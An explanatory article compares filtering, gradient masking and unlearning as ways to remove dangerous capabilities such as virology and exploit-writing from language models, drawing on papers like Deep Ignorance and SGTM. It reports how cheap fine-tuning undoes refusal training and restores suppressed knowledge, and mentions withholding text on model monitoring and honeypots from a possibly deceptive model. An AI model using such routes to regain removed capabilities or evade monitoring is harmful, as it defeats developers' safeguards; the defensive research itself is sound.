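# Localizing dangerous capabilities during training versus removing them afterward

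## Removing a capability and hiding it

Some of the knowledge that large language models learn from their training text is dual use, meaning it can serve harmful purposes as well as beneficial ones. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* gives the example of virology, which can help a researcher create a vaccine or help an attacker design a pathogen. A developer who does not want a model to have such knowledge can leave the relevant text out of training (data filtering). The developer can also train on the text but steer what the model learns from it into parameters chosen in advance, then delete those parameters (localization followed by ablation), or train normally and try to remove the knowledge from the finished model (post hoc unlearning). All three methods can produce a model that fails a test on the dangerous subject, but they differ in what they leave in the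 network, which affects how easily someone can restore the knowledge.

"Capability" has no strict definition in this field. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) defines it informally as the ability to perform a particular type of task. In practice, researchers specify a capability with two sets of examples. The forget set shows what the model should lose, and the retain set shows what it should keep. These examples represent a subject and need not be taken from the training data. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote et al., 2025) points out that removing a capability therefore differs from unlearning for privacy, which aims to erase the influence of particular records.

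The forget set in an experiment is usually a stand-in for dangerous material. Lee and colleagues remove Korean from one model and multiplication and division from another. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) remove biology from a model they trained on Wikipedia, and in *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) work on medicine. These results carry over to weapons knowledge only if models learn and lose it in a similar way to these stand-ins.

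### What training does to a network

Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers with the same basic design. A transformer takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a list of numbers, a vector. One layer changes these vectors in two stages. First, several attention heads work side by side, and each lets a token's vector take in information from the vectors of earlier tokens, so that a pronoun can pick up the noun to which it refers. Then a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, processes each token's vector *x* separately. The MLP consists of neurons. Neuron *j* combines *x* with its input weights *w*ⱼ into a single number, passes that number through a simple non-linear function σ, and contributes its output vector *v*ⱼ in proportion to the result:

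MLP(*x*) = Σⱼ σ(*w*ⱼ · *x*) *v*ⱼ

Shilov and colleagues trained a small model with 64 million parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Each layer has 32 attention heads and 2,048 MLP neurons. The MLP's output is a sum with one term per neuron, so setting a neuron's weights to zero removes its term and leaves the others unchanged. This makes it possible to delete part of a layer. However, the layers above then receive a slightly different input from the one they learned with, so the rest of the model may still perform worse.

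Training starts from a prediction. The model assigns a probability *p* to the token that actually comes next, and the loss is −log *p*: about 0.69 if the right token got a probability of one half, about 4.6 if it got one in a hundred. The gradient gives, for every parameter, the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. A training step moves all the parameters a short way in the opposite direction:

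θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ is the parameters, L is the loss, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Pretraining repeats this update over billions or trillions of tokens. Fine-tuning continues the same procedure on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Anyone with the parameters and suitable hardware can fine-tune the model.

Standard training does not confine knowledge of virology to one set of parameters. A sentence about viruses can change any parameter that took part in predicting it, and many of those parameters are also used for ordinary biology and ordinary English. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) raises this problem as an objection to removing capabilities from finished models, whose internal organization makes precise removal difficult.

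Some models replace the single MLP in a layer with a mixture of experts, which consists of many parallel sub-networks (the experts) and a small router that picks a few of them for each token. Such a model can have far more parameters than it uses on any one token.

### Refusal, suppression and absence

A model that gives no useful answer to a dangerous question may be in any of three states, and further training is the quickest way to tell which.

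The mildest way to hide a capability is to fine-tune the model to refuse certain requests, which leaves the knowledge needed to answer them in the weights. An attacker who trains such a model only has to undo the refusals, which takes very little training. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes a 2024 attack that compromised the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo with as few as ten adversarially designed examples, for less than $0.20 in fees.

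A model with a suppressed capability performs badly even when it doesn't refuse. It answers test questions wrongly and has a high loss on the forget set. But its weights still hold most of what the capability needs, so further training restores it much faster than a model could learn it from scratch. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compares this to a finding in a 2023 paper by Jain and colleagues, that fine-tuning tends to put a thin "wrapper" over a capability without changing what lies underneath. O'Brien and colleagues report that attackers can consistently undo existing tamper-resistance methods within several hundred fine-tuning steps or fewer. Even fine-tuning on unrelated text sometimes restores a suppressed capability by accident.

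A model never has the capability if its training data did not contain the relevant material, so an attacker has to teach it the subject through further training rather than uncover hidden knowledge. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiments with 6.9-billion-parameter models, this was more than ten times slower than overcoming post-training safeguards. Roland and colleagues still expect an attacker with enough data or computing power to recover part of a capability from a filtered model, so the useful measure is how much training an attacker needs.

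A model with a suppressed capability can behave just like one that never had it. Lee and colleagues trained a model until its outputs matched those of a model that had never seen the forget data, but it still relearned the capability faster than that model did. Researchers therefore use relearning attacks, in which they fine-tune the treated model on forget data and measure how quickly the capability returns. Roland and colleagues fine-tune every model in their larger experiments on the same 512 sequences, about half a million tokens, and compare the lowest loss each one reaches. Lee and colleagues repeat the attack at several learning rates and keep the strongest recovery, because a badly tuned attack makes any model look safe.

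A model from which the developer has deleted a set of specialized parameters is hard to place in either class, because some of the knowledge may have been stored elsewhere during training. If the deleted parameters held all the knowledge, the model should relearn it about as slowly as one that never had it. Otherwise, an attacker can restore it faster.

### Who might want the capability back

How much these distinctions matter depends on an adversary's access to the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a range of access levels, from models that nobody outside the company can use to models that anyone can download and modify. Three points in that range need different defences.

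A user behind an interface can only send text and read the reply, so the developer can combine safeguards such as refusal training, classifiers that screen requests and answers, and account monitoring. None of these is fully reliable, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions one project that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Removing the capability from the weights adds a different kind of protection, because the model can then give little dangerous help even if a user talks it out of refusing. But O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could still use dangerous information placed in the prompt, for example by a search tool, although they add that a person with such a tool could simply read the source. Their point seems right for facts that are easy to find and understand, but weaker where the hard part is putting scattered material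 together.

A customer with fine-tuning access uploads training examples, and the provider trains a private copy of the model on them. The customer never sees the weights, but the training changes them, which may undo refusal training and bring back a suppressed capability. The provider can still inspect the uploaded examples and screen the altered model's inputs and outputs.

OpenAI is narrowing this kind of access. In May 2026 it closed self-serve fine-tuning to organizations that had not used it before, and from January 6, 2027 existing customers will not be able to start new jobs either. Microsoft, by contrast, extended training of two older OpenAI models for its current customers in February 2026, according to a company blog post by davevoutila (2026), *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*. *The Open-Weight Paradox* treats attacks through such services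 as a reason to think that restricting open weights is misdirected. That goes too far, because published weights, unlike a fine-tuning service, cannot be withdrawn.

An adversary who holds the weights is the hardest to stop. This may be a person who downloaded an open-weight model or a thief who copied a closed one (there were no known publicly confirmed thefts as of December 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*). The adversary runs the model without the developer's classifiers or account monitoring. According to *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026), guard models that screen inputs and outputs are also useful in deployment but cannot prevent changes to the weights. The adversary chooses the data, the learning rate and the length of training, and can start again after a failed attempt. The developer's only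 remaining protection is the difficulty of recovering the suppressed capability by adversarial fine-tuning, which Glarou and Jaggi call tamper resistance.

### When the developer has to decide

Each removal method changes a different part of the training procedure. Filtering discards documents before training, so they contribute nothing to the loss. Localization keeps the documents but blocks or limits their updates to most of the network. Post hoc unlearning starts after pretraining. In its simplest form, it reverses the training step on the forget set to raise the loss there, while ordinary steps keep the loss low on the retain set. When a method is applied determines how much the developer has to know in advance.

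| Route | What the developer must settle before training | What can wait until afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | The unwanted subjects, and whether to keep or discard each document or passage | Teaching a discarded subject to the model after all, by further training |
| Localization and ablation | The unwanted subjects, the parameters reserved for each, and labels for at least part of the data | Whether to delete each reserved part, separately for each deployment |
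| Post hoc unlearning | Nothing about the unwanted subject | The subject, the forget and retain sets, the method and its strength |

The two earlier routes therefore require developers to predict which capabilities will be dangerous. A developer who reserved parameters for virology and nuclear physics has no separate chemistry parameters to delete when chemistry turns out to be the problem. Companies do get surprised in this way after training is over. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that their safety frameworks commonly call for a capability evaluation before mitigation, and that in 2025 several developers could not rule out that their new models had crossed a danger threshold.

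*Pristine Models* (2026), which isolates unsafe concepts in image generators during pretraining, concludes that pretraining methods suit restrictions known in advance and post hoc methods suit those that emerge later. The same division makes sense for language models. Most of the developer safety frameworks listed in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* already cover biological weapons, so those developers have little excuse for discovering the problem after training. But this division leaves dangers discovered after training to post hoc methods, whose results are the easiest to undo.

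### The oracle model and the price of retraining

Researchers judge these methods against an oracle model, which represents complete removal because it is trained from scratch on the original training data minus everything directly related to the unwanted capability. Lee and colleagues compare the oracle with a reference model, which has the capability and is the starting point for unlearning. In their language experiment, both models have 100 million parameters. The reference model was trained on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and the oracle on only the English. A removal method succeeds to the extent that the resulting model behaves like the oracle, both in ordinary use and under a relearning attack.

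Telling Korean from English is easy, so that oracle comes close to the definition. Nobody can separate dangerous web text from harmless web text as accurately. In larger experiments, researchers compare against a model trained on imperfectly filtered data, which approximates the oracle only as well as the filter works.

An oracle, trained without the data on a subject, can still predict text about that subject fairly well. Roland and colleagues trained a 26-million-parameter model on children's stories with certain topics left out. On one missing topic, stories about deadlines, it predicted text as well as the full-data model had after 65 percent of its training, because stories on other topics share most of the same language. Removal can aim for that level of performance. Pushing a model below it means damaging knowledge that the model could have gained from the retained text.

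If the oracle is the standard, a developer can try to train one. For a single, stable list of forbidden subjects, filtering the training data can come close, and it is a serious option. But every new restriction requires another complete training run, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars.

Training a separate model for each group of users multiplies the cost. A vetted biosecurity laboratory may need the virology that the public version should lack, while a security firm needs only the material on cyberattacks. Roland and colleagues call the set of capabilities in one such version its capability profile. With four subjects to switch on or off, there are 2⁴, or sixteen, possible profiles, and with ten there are 1,024. Sixteen training runs at even $100 million each would come to $1.6 billion, before the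 cost of hosting sixteen separate models, some for only a handful of customers. Roland and colleagues designed their removable modules to avoid this. Four modules inside one model give the same sixteen configurations from a single training run.

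## Deciding what to remove and labelling the data

Whichever method a developer chooses, someone first has to decide whether removing a capability would reduce the danger in question, and then label the text that teaches that capability. If they choose the wrong material, the danger remains however well the deletion works.

### Knowledge, skills and tendencies

Removal suits precise factual knowledge best. A protocol for growing a particular virus contains reagents, temperatures and strain names that a model cannot easily infer, and only a small share of web documents mention them. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is why filtering worked in their biology experiments.

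Tendencies are harder to remove, because a model needs no rare information to be toxic, comply with harmful requests or deceive a user. O'Brien and colleagues tested this on two 1.7-billion-parameter chat models from a 2025 paper by Maini and colleagues. One had been trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. It was only slightly harder to fine-tune into complying with harmful requests than the other model, but much easier to sway with a prompt full of examples of compliance. Maini and colleagues had suggested that a model sometimes has to understand harmful behaviour to resist it. That would explain the vulnerability to prompts, though two small models are weak evidence for it.

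Similarly, filtering out deception looks hopeless because novels, histories and news reports are full of it. A developer could instead remove information that would be useful to a deceptive model. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford suggest, but do not test, filtering text about how developers monitor models and about honeypots, which are staged opportunities to misbehave.

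Some dangerous skills fall between facts and tendencies, because a model can build them out of general ability. To find a flaw in software, a model has to read unfamiliar code, guess where it might break and run tests. Ordinary programming gives it practice in all three, so a developer could remove every document about hacking from the training data and still produce a model that is good at hacking.

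### The case of Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot AI tried this kind of removal on Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model it announced in October 2026. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) summarizes the company's account. Moonshot noticed that the model got steadily better at exploiting software flaws as the amount of training after pretraining increased. It traced the improvement to security-related text in the mid-training data (a selected set that a model sees late in training) and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Moonshot removed the security material from both stages and kept the general coding tasks.

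The company then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts, using an in-house test based on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. The version without the cuts solved 90.5 percent of the tasks and the released model solved 81 percent, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3 percent. Further training had added 57.2 percentage points, and the cuts removed 9.5 of them, or about a sixth.

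General coding practice may have taught the model most of the skill, or the model may already have had the necessary security knowledge. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of K3, so the cuts did not affect anything K3 learned in its original pretraining. The comparison cannot distinguish between the two explanations. It is good evidence that removing security material late in training achieves little, but much weaker evidence about filtering from the start.

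Moonshot's goal was also modest. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), the company wanted to avoid publishing weights that would advance the frontier of cyber capability. By Moonshot's count, a rival open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7 percent on the same test. The cuts moved K3.1 Pro from above that score to below it. This meets the goal, but anyone with suitable hardware can still run a model that solves four out of five exploit tasks.

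Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that developers should not try to remove this skill, because data filtering fails against attackers who control open-weight models or build offensive tools themselves, and defenders need the same abilities. This is a good reason to give security teams a capable model, but a weaker reason to give one to everybody. A developer who can offer different capability profiles can give security teams the skill without giving it to everybody.

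### Entanglement with useful subjects

A dangerous subject is entangled with a useful one when both rely on the same text or ability. For example, a security team looking for a flaw to repair does almost the same work as an attacker looking for one to exploit. Removing such dual-use knowledge from a model takes it away from all users, whatever their purpose.

Rathi and Radford chose their stand-in subjects to measure this damage. They tried to remove medicine while keeping biology, its nearest neighbour, and tracked how well each model predicted biology papers. They filtered between 3 and 50 percent of all training tokens, and stricter filtering removed more medicine but also did more damage to biology. A developer therefore has to decide how strictly to filter based on how much ordinary biology the public version of a model should know.

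### Filtering whole documents

Several leading developers have mentioned filtering harmful text out of pretraining data, but O'Brien and colleagues note that none had said precisely what it filtered, how much, or how well the filter worked. In *Deep Ignorance* they document a complete attempt. They aimed to remove the biology covered by WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons, on which guessing scores 25 percent. The benchmark comes with 24,453 scientific papers on the dangerous biology topics and 66,360 on general biology, and these papers served as labelled examples of what to discard and what to keep.

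The pipeline begins with a keyword blocklist. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, read 15,231 of the papers on dangerous topics and extracted technical terms that rarely occur in ordinary text. It then reviewed the terms and dropped those irrelevant to biological risk. The researchers also dropped terms that were too common in general biology, which left 6,178. Dangerous and benign knowledge are still entangled in the list, which includes "inactivated vaccine", "memory B cells" and "bioinformatics". Documents with fewer than two of the terms go straight into the training set, and 91.58 percent of the pretraining documents did.

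In the second stage, ModernBERT-Large, a small text classifier that the researchers fine-tuned on 198,184 labelled documents, estimates the probability that each remaining document covers the dangerous topics. The pipeline discards a document if this estimate exceeds 0.0105, or just over 1 percent. Building the two-stage pipeline and running it on all the data took 2.62 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, which is 0.83 percent of the 3.14 × 10²² used to train one model.

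O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, 500 billion of web text followed by 50 billion of mid-training data with more science and question answering. The "strong" filter uses only the blocklist and discards every flagged document, which removed 8.42 percent of the pretraining documents and 9.36 percent of the mid-training documents. The "weak" filter is the same for pretraining, but in mid-training it keeps flagged documents that the classifier clears, so it removed only 4.96 percent of the mid-training documents. For the models trained on filtered data, some documents were repeated to reach the full number of tokens.

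| Model | WMDP biology, all questions | Questions that are hard to guess from the options alone | Options hidden from the model | Average of four general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

Both filtered models score close to chance when the researchers hide the four options and compare the probability each model assigns to each answer on its own. They score higher when the options are shown, perhaps because they use cues in the wording. Neither shows a clear loss on the general benchmarks. However, the unfiltered model also had limited knowledge of the subject. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once it passed 50 percent on WMDP biology, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a public model of similar size, scores 72.4 percent.

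Next they attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the 24,453 papers in the forget set. The longest attacks ran for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, equivalent to two passes through the papers. The filtered models still showed little of the dangerous knowledge afterward, and fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text did not raise their scores.

This is a large improvement on earlier safeguards, but the attack took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands more. They expect getting good training data to be the bigger obstacle, since the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make. That cost may deter a casual attacker, but the papers in those datasets came from PubMed, a public index of biomedical literature. An attacker could collect similar papers with a keyword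 search much like the blocklist.

### What filtering leaves possible

To measure how well filtered models use what they read in a prompt, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of papers in the forget set. They asked the models each question with and without the abstract in the prompt. With the abstract, both the filtered models and the unfiltered one did well, so filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to understand them.

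Circuit breaking, a post hoc method, partly closes this gap. It trains small additional sets of weights until dangerous text produces scrambled activity inside the network, while activity on harmless text stays the same. Filtered models with circuit breaking resisted answering even when the abstract contained the answer, and they held up better against prompts with worked examples. Without filtering, circuit breaking quickly stopped working when the researchers fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia. No combination of defences withstood an attacker who first fine-tuned the model on the dangerous papers and then put the abstract in the prompt.

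O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the model falsehoods instead of only leaving it ignorant. They had Claude rewrite the dangerous papers with errors, subtle in one version and absurd in another, and added the rewritten papers to the mid-training data. In some tests, this made the model slightly slower to learn the real material, but it often raised the benchmark scores it was meant to lower. The researchers speculate that training on so much text that resembled biology papers taught the model to recognize what answers to biology questions usually look like.

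### Counting the label errors

Filters make mistakes in both directions. A false negative is a dangerous document that the filter keeps, and a false positive is a harmless one that it discards. O'Brien and colleagues tested the keyword blocklist on a labelled set whose composition they report as 10,809 documents on the dangerous topics and 19,521 others. Recall, the share of dangerous documents that the blocklist flagged, was 98.21 percent. Precision, the share of flagged documents that were in fact dangerous, was 44.02 percent. These rates imply roughly the following counts:

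| | Flagged | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| On the dangerous topics | 10,616 | 193 |
| Other documents | 13,500 | 6,021 |

The blocklist therefore discarded about 70 harmless documents for every dangerous one it missed. This ratio would be different on the web, because more than a third of the test documents were on the dangerous topics, and many of the others were biology papers or web pages that contained terms from the blocklist.

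Suppose that 1 percent of the 410 million pretraining documents, or 4.1 million, covered the dangerous topics and that recall stayed the same. The blocklist would then miss about 73,000 dangerous documents. It actually discarded 34.5 million documents, or 8.42 percent of the corpus, so about 30.5 million of those would have been harmless and precision would be about 12 percent. O'Brien and colleagues did not measure the real figures because labelling enough web documents would have been too difficult.

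In this example, the dangerous documents that the filter misses outnumber the papers in the fine-tuning attack by three to one. The strongly filtered model still scored at chance with the options hidden. A model of this size apparently learns little from a small amount of dangerous text spread among half a trillion other tokens, although a more capable model might learn more from the same text.

False positives remove useful knowledge from the training data, and the classifier reduced this loss. It kept nearly half of the flagged mid-training documents, which raised the average general score from 55.5 to 57.9 percent, while the average of the two harder WMDP measures rose by only half a point. Raising the classifier's threshold to 0.5 and using it in both stages would have removed just 0.94 percent of pretraining documents, but such a lenient filter risks more false negatives.

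Nearly all the expert-labelled examples are scientific papers, but dangerous facts on the web might appear in a lecture transcript or an exam. O'Brien and colleagues therefore had a language model rewrite papers in those forms. They also added about 75,000 web documents labelled by Llama, which they had told to count borderline cases as dangerous. The blocklist comes from the same collection of papers as the questions in the WMDP benchmark, so the filter may fit WMDP better than it would fit a real list of dangerous knowledge.

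Localization could make missing labels less of a problem, because unlabelled dangerous text tends to train the parameters that already specialize in the subject, an effect called absorption. Filtering has no comparable way to contain what the model learns from a dangerous document that the filter fails to remove.

### Filtering token by token

When a long, harmless article contains one dangerous paragraph, a document filter must either discard the whole article or keep the dangerous paragraph. Even short passages can teach a model something. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model trained on English documents, picked up basic French from phrases quoted in them. They propose labelling each token and excluding only the dangerous ones.

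They do this in two ways. Loss masking leaves the whole document in front of the model but gives it no credit or blame for predicting a forget token:

L = −Σₜ *m*ₜ log *p*ₜ

This is the ordinary loss with a weight *m*ₜ on each token *t*, which is 0 for forget tokens and 1 for all others. The model still reads the forget tokens as context for what comes next, so it may learn something about them indirectly. Token removal prevents this by also replacing each forget token with a placeholder, but the placeholders leave gaps in the text.

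Token labels are harder to obtain than document labels. Rathi and Radford started with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity (here, that of Google's Gemma 2 9B) into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a recognizable topic. Other language models then picked out the 600 features related to medicine. Rathi and Radford labelled a token as medical if it activated at least two of these features unusually strongly (four standard deviations above the mean). They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one of the features, so that it covered "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter".

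Running this procedure on an entire training set would take too much compute, so the researchers used 8.2 million labelled tokens to train a classifier that needs less. It reads the text in both directions, because "virus" may be a medical or a computer security term depending on the words around it. The final version has 224 million parameters. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is 0.894 on web text.

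Rathi and Radford trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages, with medicine as the subject to be removed. For the same loss of medical knowledge, token filtering harmed knowledge of biology less than document filtering did. The gap in effectiveness between the two methods was widest in the largest models. A 1.8-billion-parameter model trained with token filtering predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power, compared with about one-thirtieth for document filtering.

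The figure of 7,000 describes text prediction, which token filtering targets directly, so question-answering tests are a useful check. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Claude Sonnet 4 judged the answers that the models with token filtering gave to common health questions to be at least ten times less correct than the unfiltered model's. These models did slightly worse in biology and not noticeably worse in other subjects.

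The results under fine-tuning are less dramatic. The researchers counted how many medical tokens an attacker needs to bring a 1.8-billion-parameter model back to the unfiltered model's performance. Compared with RMU, a post hoc unlearning method, token removal multiplied that number by 13, loss masking by 3 and document filtering by only 1.5. *Deep Ignorance* reported a tenfold advantage for document filtering. The two experiments differ in subject, model size, unlearning method and measure of recovery, so they do not contradict each other, but the advantage of document filtering depends on the setting.

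Token filters are also sensitive to wrong labels. When Rathi and Radford flipped some labels at random, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering its threshold, which removes nearly all the medical text along with much harmless text. Larger models can still learn much of the harmless material from what remains, although the researchers found that aggressive filters lowered performance in all areas.

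A classifier can be more accurate than the labels it was trained on. Rathi and Radford trained a large classifier on labels from a small, inaccurate one. The large classifier became more accurate than the small one at the token level, but less accurate at the document level. This matters for dangerous subjects, where experts may be able to label only a small sample and developers have to extend those judgements to billions of tokens.

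A model that knows nothing about a subject should still recognize it well enough to decline to answer. After refusal training, models trained with token removal refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary requests. The model trained with document filtering refused medical questions and ordinary requests at similar rates. But the filtered models were poor at telling one medical field from another, such as neurology from infectious disease, so a developer would have trouble training them to refuse questions about one missing field and attempt those about another.

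### Looking the knowledge up or working it out

A capable enough model may not need the text removed from its training data. It could find the facts with a search tool or derive them from related subjects that the developer kept. A commenter discusses this objection under the post by Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues that introduces their removable modules, called GRAM (Gradient Routed Auxiliary Modules), and imagines a user who feeds an advanced model huge amounts of virology, from which it works out how to build a biological weapon. The developer of a closed model could notice the virology in the prompt and step in before the model gives dangerous instructions. Even without monitoring, the user would have to pay for the model to process millions of tokens that a model trained on virology would not need.

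Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as their models grew, but they worry that the trend could reverse if much larger models can learn a subject from the few samples the filter misses, or from a handful of examples in a prompt. They argue that such a model would have to reason at length about the missing subject before answering, and that this written reasoning would give a monitoring system much more to detect. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model's ability to learn from information in its prompt could also be useful, because a provider could keep dual-use facts in a separate database and let the model consult it only when working for trusted users.

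The replies about monitoring and controlled databases apply only to closed models. Someone who downloads a model still has to gather the material and pay for the computation, but this is getting easier. Kimi K3.1 Pro accepts a million tokens at once, enough for about 160 of the papers used in the *Deep Ignorance* attack, which average about 6,200 tokens each.

A model should also be able to work out missing knowledge more easily in hacking than in virology. With access to a computer, it can run a guessed exploit, see where it fails and try again within seconds. Testing a guessed virology protocol requires somebody to carry out the experiment. Filtering is therefore more likely to work against biological weapons than against hacking, at least while the missing facts are hard to find and the model has no access to a laboratory.

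## Masking gradients during training

Localization depends on controlling which parameters learn from which text. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a technique of the same name for doing this, and several later localization methods build on it.

### Blocking part of the backward pass

Every training step has a forward pass, in which the model predicts the next token, and a backward pass, which works back from the loss through the layers to find the gradient for each parameter. A value *v* inside the network affects the loss only through the values *u* that the network computes directly from it, so the effect of *v* is a sum over those values. Gradient routing multiplies each term in the sum by a weight α, which can differ from one training example to the next:

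∂L/∂v = Σᵤ α(v,u) · ∂L/∂u · ∂u/∂v

If every α is 1, this is ordinary training. If an α is 0, no gradient flows back through that connection, so the example does not update the parameters behind it through that path. The forward pass does not change, so the whole network still contributes to the prediction. In practice, Cloud and colleagues apply these weights, or masks, to a few layers, with one mask for forget text and another for retain text.

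To remove a capability, the researchers use a procedure called "expand, route, ablate". They add new neurons to certain layers of an untrained model. During training, all neurons learn from retain text, but on selected forget tokens the original neurons in those layers learn at a reduced rate. This rate can be negative, which pushes the original neurons away from the forget text. After training, they delete the new neurons and briefly fine-tune the model on retain text to repair the damage.

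Later methods have replaced this version of gradient routing, so its results are mainly of historical interest. The first test used a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. The forget set was every story containing a word such as "forest", "tree" or "woodland", about a fifth of the data. Cloud and colleagues varied how many of these stories they labeled and treated the unlabeled ones as retain data. When labels were missing, gradient routing raised the loss on forget stories more than data filtering did, even after retraining on 64 of those stories. With complete labels, filtering resisted retraining best, and gradient routing did about as well as the post hoc method RMU after the researchers corrected for the general damage gradient routing did to the model. That damage grew with the amount of text they routed.

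The second test used a 0.7-billion-parameter model and much cruder labels. The researchers routed 20 tokens, including "RNA", "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting these neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on the WMDP biology papers and by 1.94 on ordinary educational web text, so the model relied on them for ordinary text too. Fine-tuning on web text for 32 steps repaired most of the damage. After up to 20 more steps on two of the biology papers, the loss on other biology papers was still 0.182 higher than before the deletion, compared with 0.032 for web text.

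The increase of 0.182 is modest and means the model gives the correct token about 17 percent less probability on average. The increase was almost as large (0.171) when the researchers left out the 20 routed tokens, so the method also affected words that nobody had labelled. However, the comparison favoured web text, because the model had more varied examples to recover it from. When the researchers later retrained the model on its ordinary training mixture instead, the loss on biology papers stayed only about 0.1 above its original level.

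### Selective Gradient Masking

Shilov and colleagues developed a stricter version, Selective Gradient Masking, which they abbreviate to SGTM. They reserve one attention head and a small group of MLP neurons in every layer as the forget part. All other parameters form the retain part. They also divide the training data into three classes: text that a classifier confidently labels as forget data, text that it confidently labels as retain data, and everything else, which they call unlabelled. Each class changes different parameters:

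| Training data | Forward pass | Backward pass | Parameters that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget | Whole model | Gradients of the retain part set to zero | Forget part |
| Retain | Forget part set to zero | Ordinary | Retain part |
| Unlabelled | Whole model | Ordinary | Both parts |

When training ends, the developer sets the forget part to zero for good.

The model processes retain text with its forget part switched off because the final model will have to work without that part. The 0.7-billion-parameter model was not trained this way, and its loss on ordinary text jumped when the researchers deleted its forget part, 80 neurons per layer. *Selective modularity*, a 2025 research agenda by two of the developers of gradient routing, recommends training this way but warns that it is risky when labels are wrong. If a dangerous document is mislabeled as retain text, the forget part is off,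 so everything the model learns from the document goes into parameters that the developer will keep. The retain class should therefore be small and reliably labeled. In their main experiments, Shilov and colleagues put only 10 to 25 percent of the harmless text in it.

SGTM also masks a different quantity. Recall that neuron *j* in an MLP has input weights *w*ⱼ and an output vector *v*ⱼ. Write *a*ⱼ for its activation, σ(*w*ⱼ · *x*), and *g* for the gradient that arrives at the MLP's output. The neuron's two gradients are:

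∂L/∂vⱼ = aⱼ g

∂L/∂wⱼ = (g · vⱼ) σ′(wⱼ · x) x

The 2024 version masks activation gradients by blocking the backward pass at *a*ⱼ. This sets the factor (*g* · *v*ⱼ) to zero, so *w*ⱼ stops learning. But that factor does not appear in the first equation, so *v*ⱼ still learns from forget text, and knowledge leaks into a neuron that the developer will keep. The block also distorts learning in earlier layers, which receive no gradient through that neuron. SGTM instead computes every gradient in full and discards those of the retain part just before the update, so neither *w*ⱼ nor *v*ⱼ changes and the forget part still receives its correct gradient. SGTM also applies the mask in all layers, while the 2024 version let some layers learn from all text.

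Shilov and colleagues compared these choices in their Wikipedia experiment, described below. With the 2024 version, the model finished training about where a model trained on filtered data was 20 percent of the way through its run. When they used SGTM but let the output vectors learn from forget text, the model kept more general knowledge, but this method balanced removal and retention less well than data filtering did.

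### Removing Spanish from a bilingual model

The first test of SGTM used data whose true labels were known. Shilov and colleagues had Claude 3 Haiku translate a large set of simple English stories into Spanish, then trained a 64-million-parameter model on the 1.2 billion tokens in both versions combined. Spanish was the capability to remove. The forget part consisted of one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 MLP neurons in each layer.

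To imitate an imperfect classifier, the researchers moved a random share of the Spanish stories into the unlabelled class. They compared SGTM with filtering that discarded only the labelled Spanish, so the filtered model still trained on the Spanish stories left unlabelled. They also trained an oracle model without any Spanish.

When the classifier missed 1 percent of the Spanish (about 7 million tokens), the SGTM model predicted Spanish almost as badly as the oracle did, while the filtered model had learned noticeably more Spanish. SGTM also made the model somewhat worse at English, about as good as the filtered model had been after 80 percent of its training. A generally weaker model would also be worse at Spanish, so the researchers compared the two at points in training where their English was equally good. The SGTM model still had the higher Spanish loss. SGTM also beat the 2024 version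 of gradient routing in both languages at every error rate.

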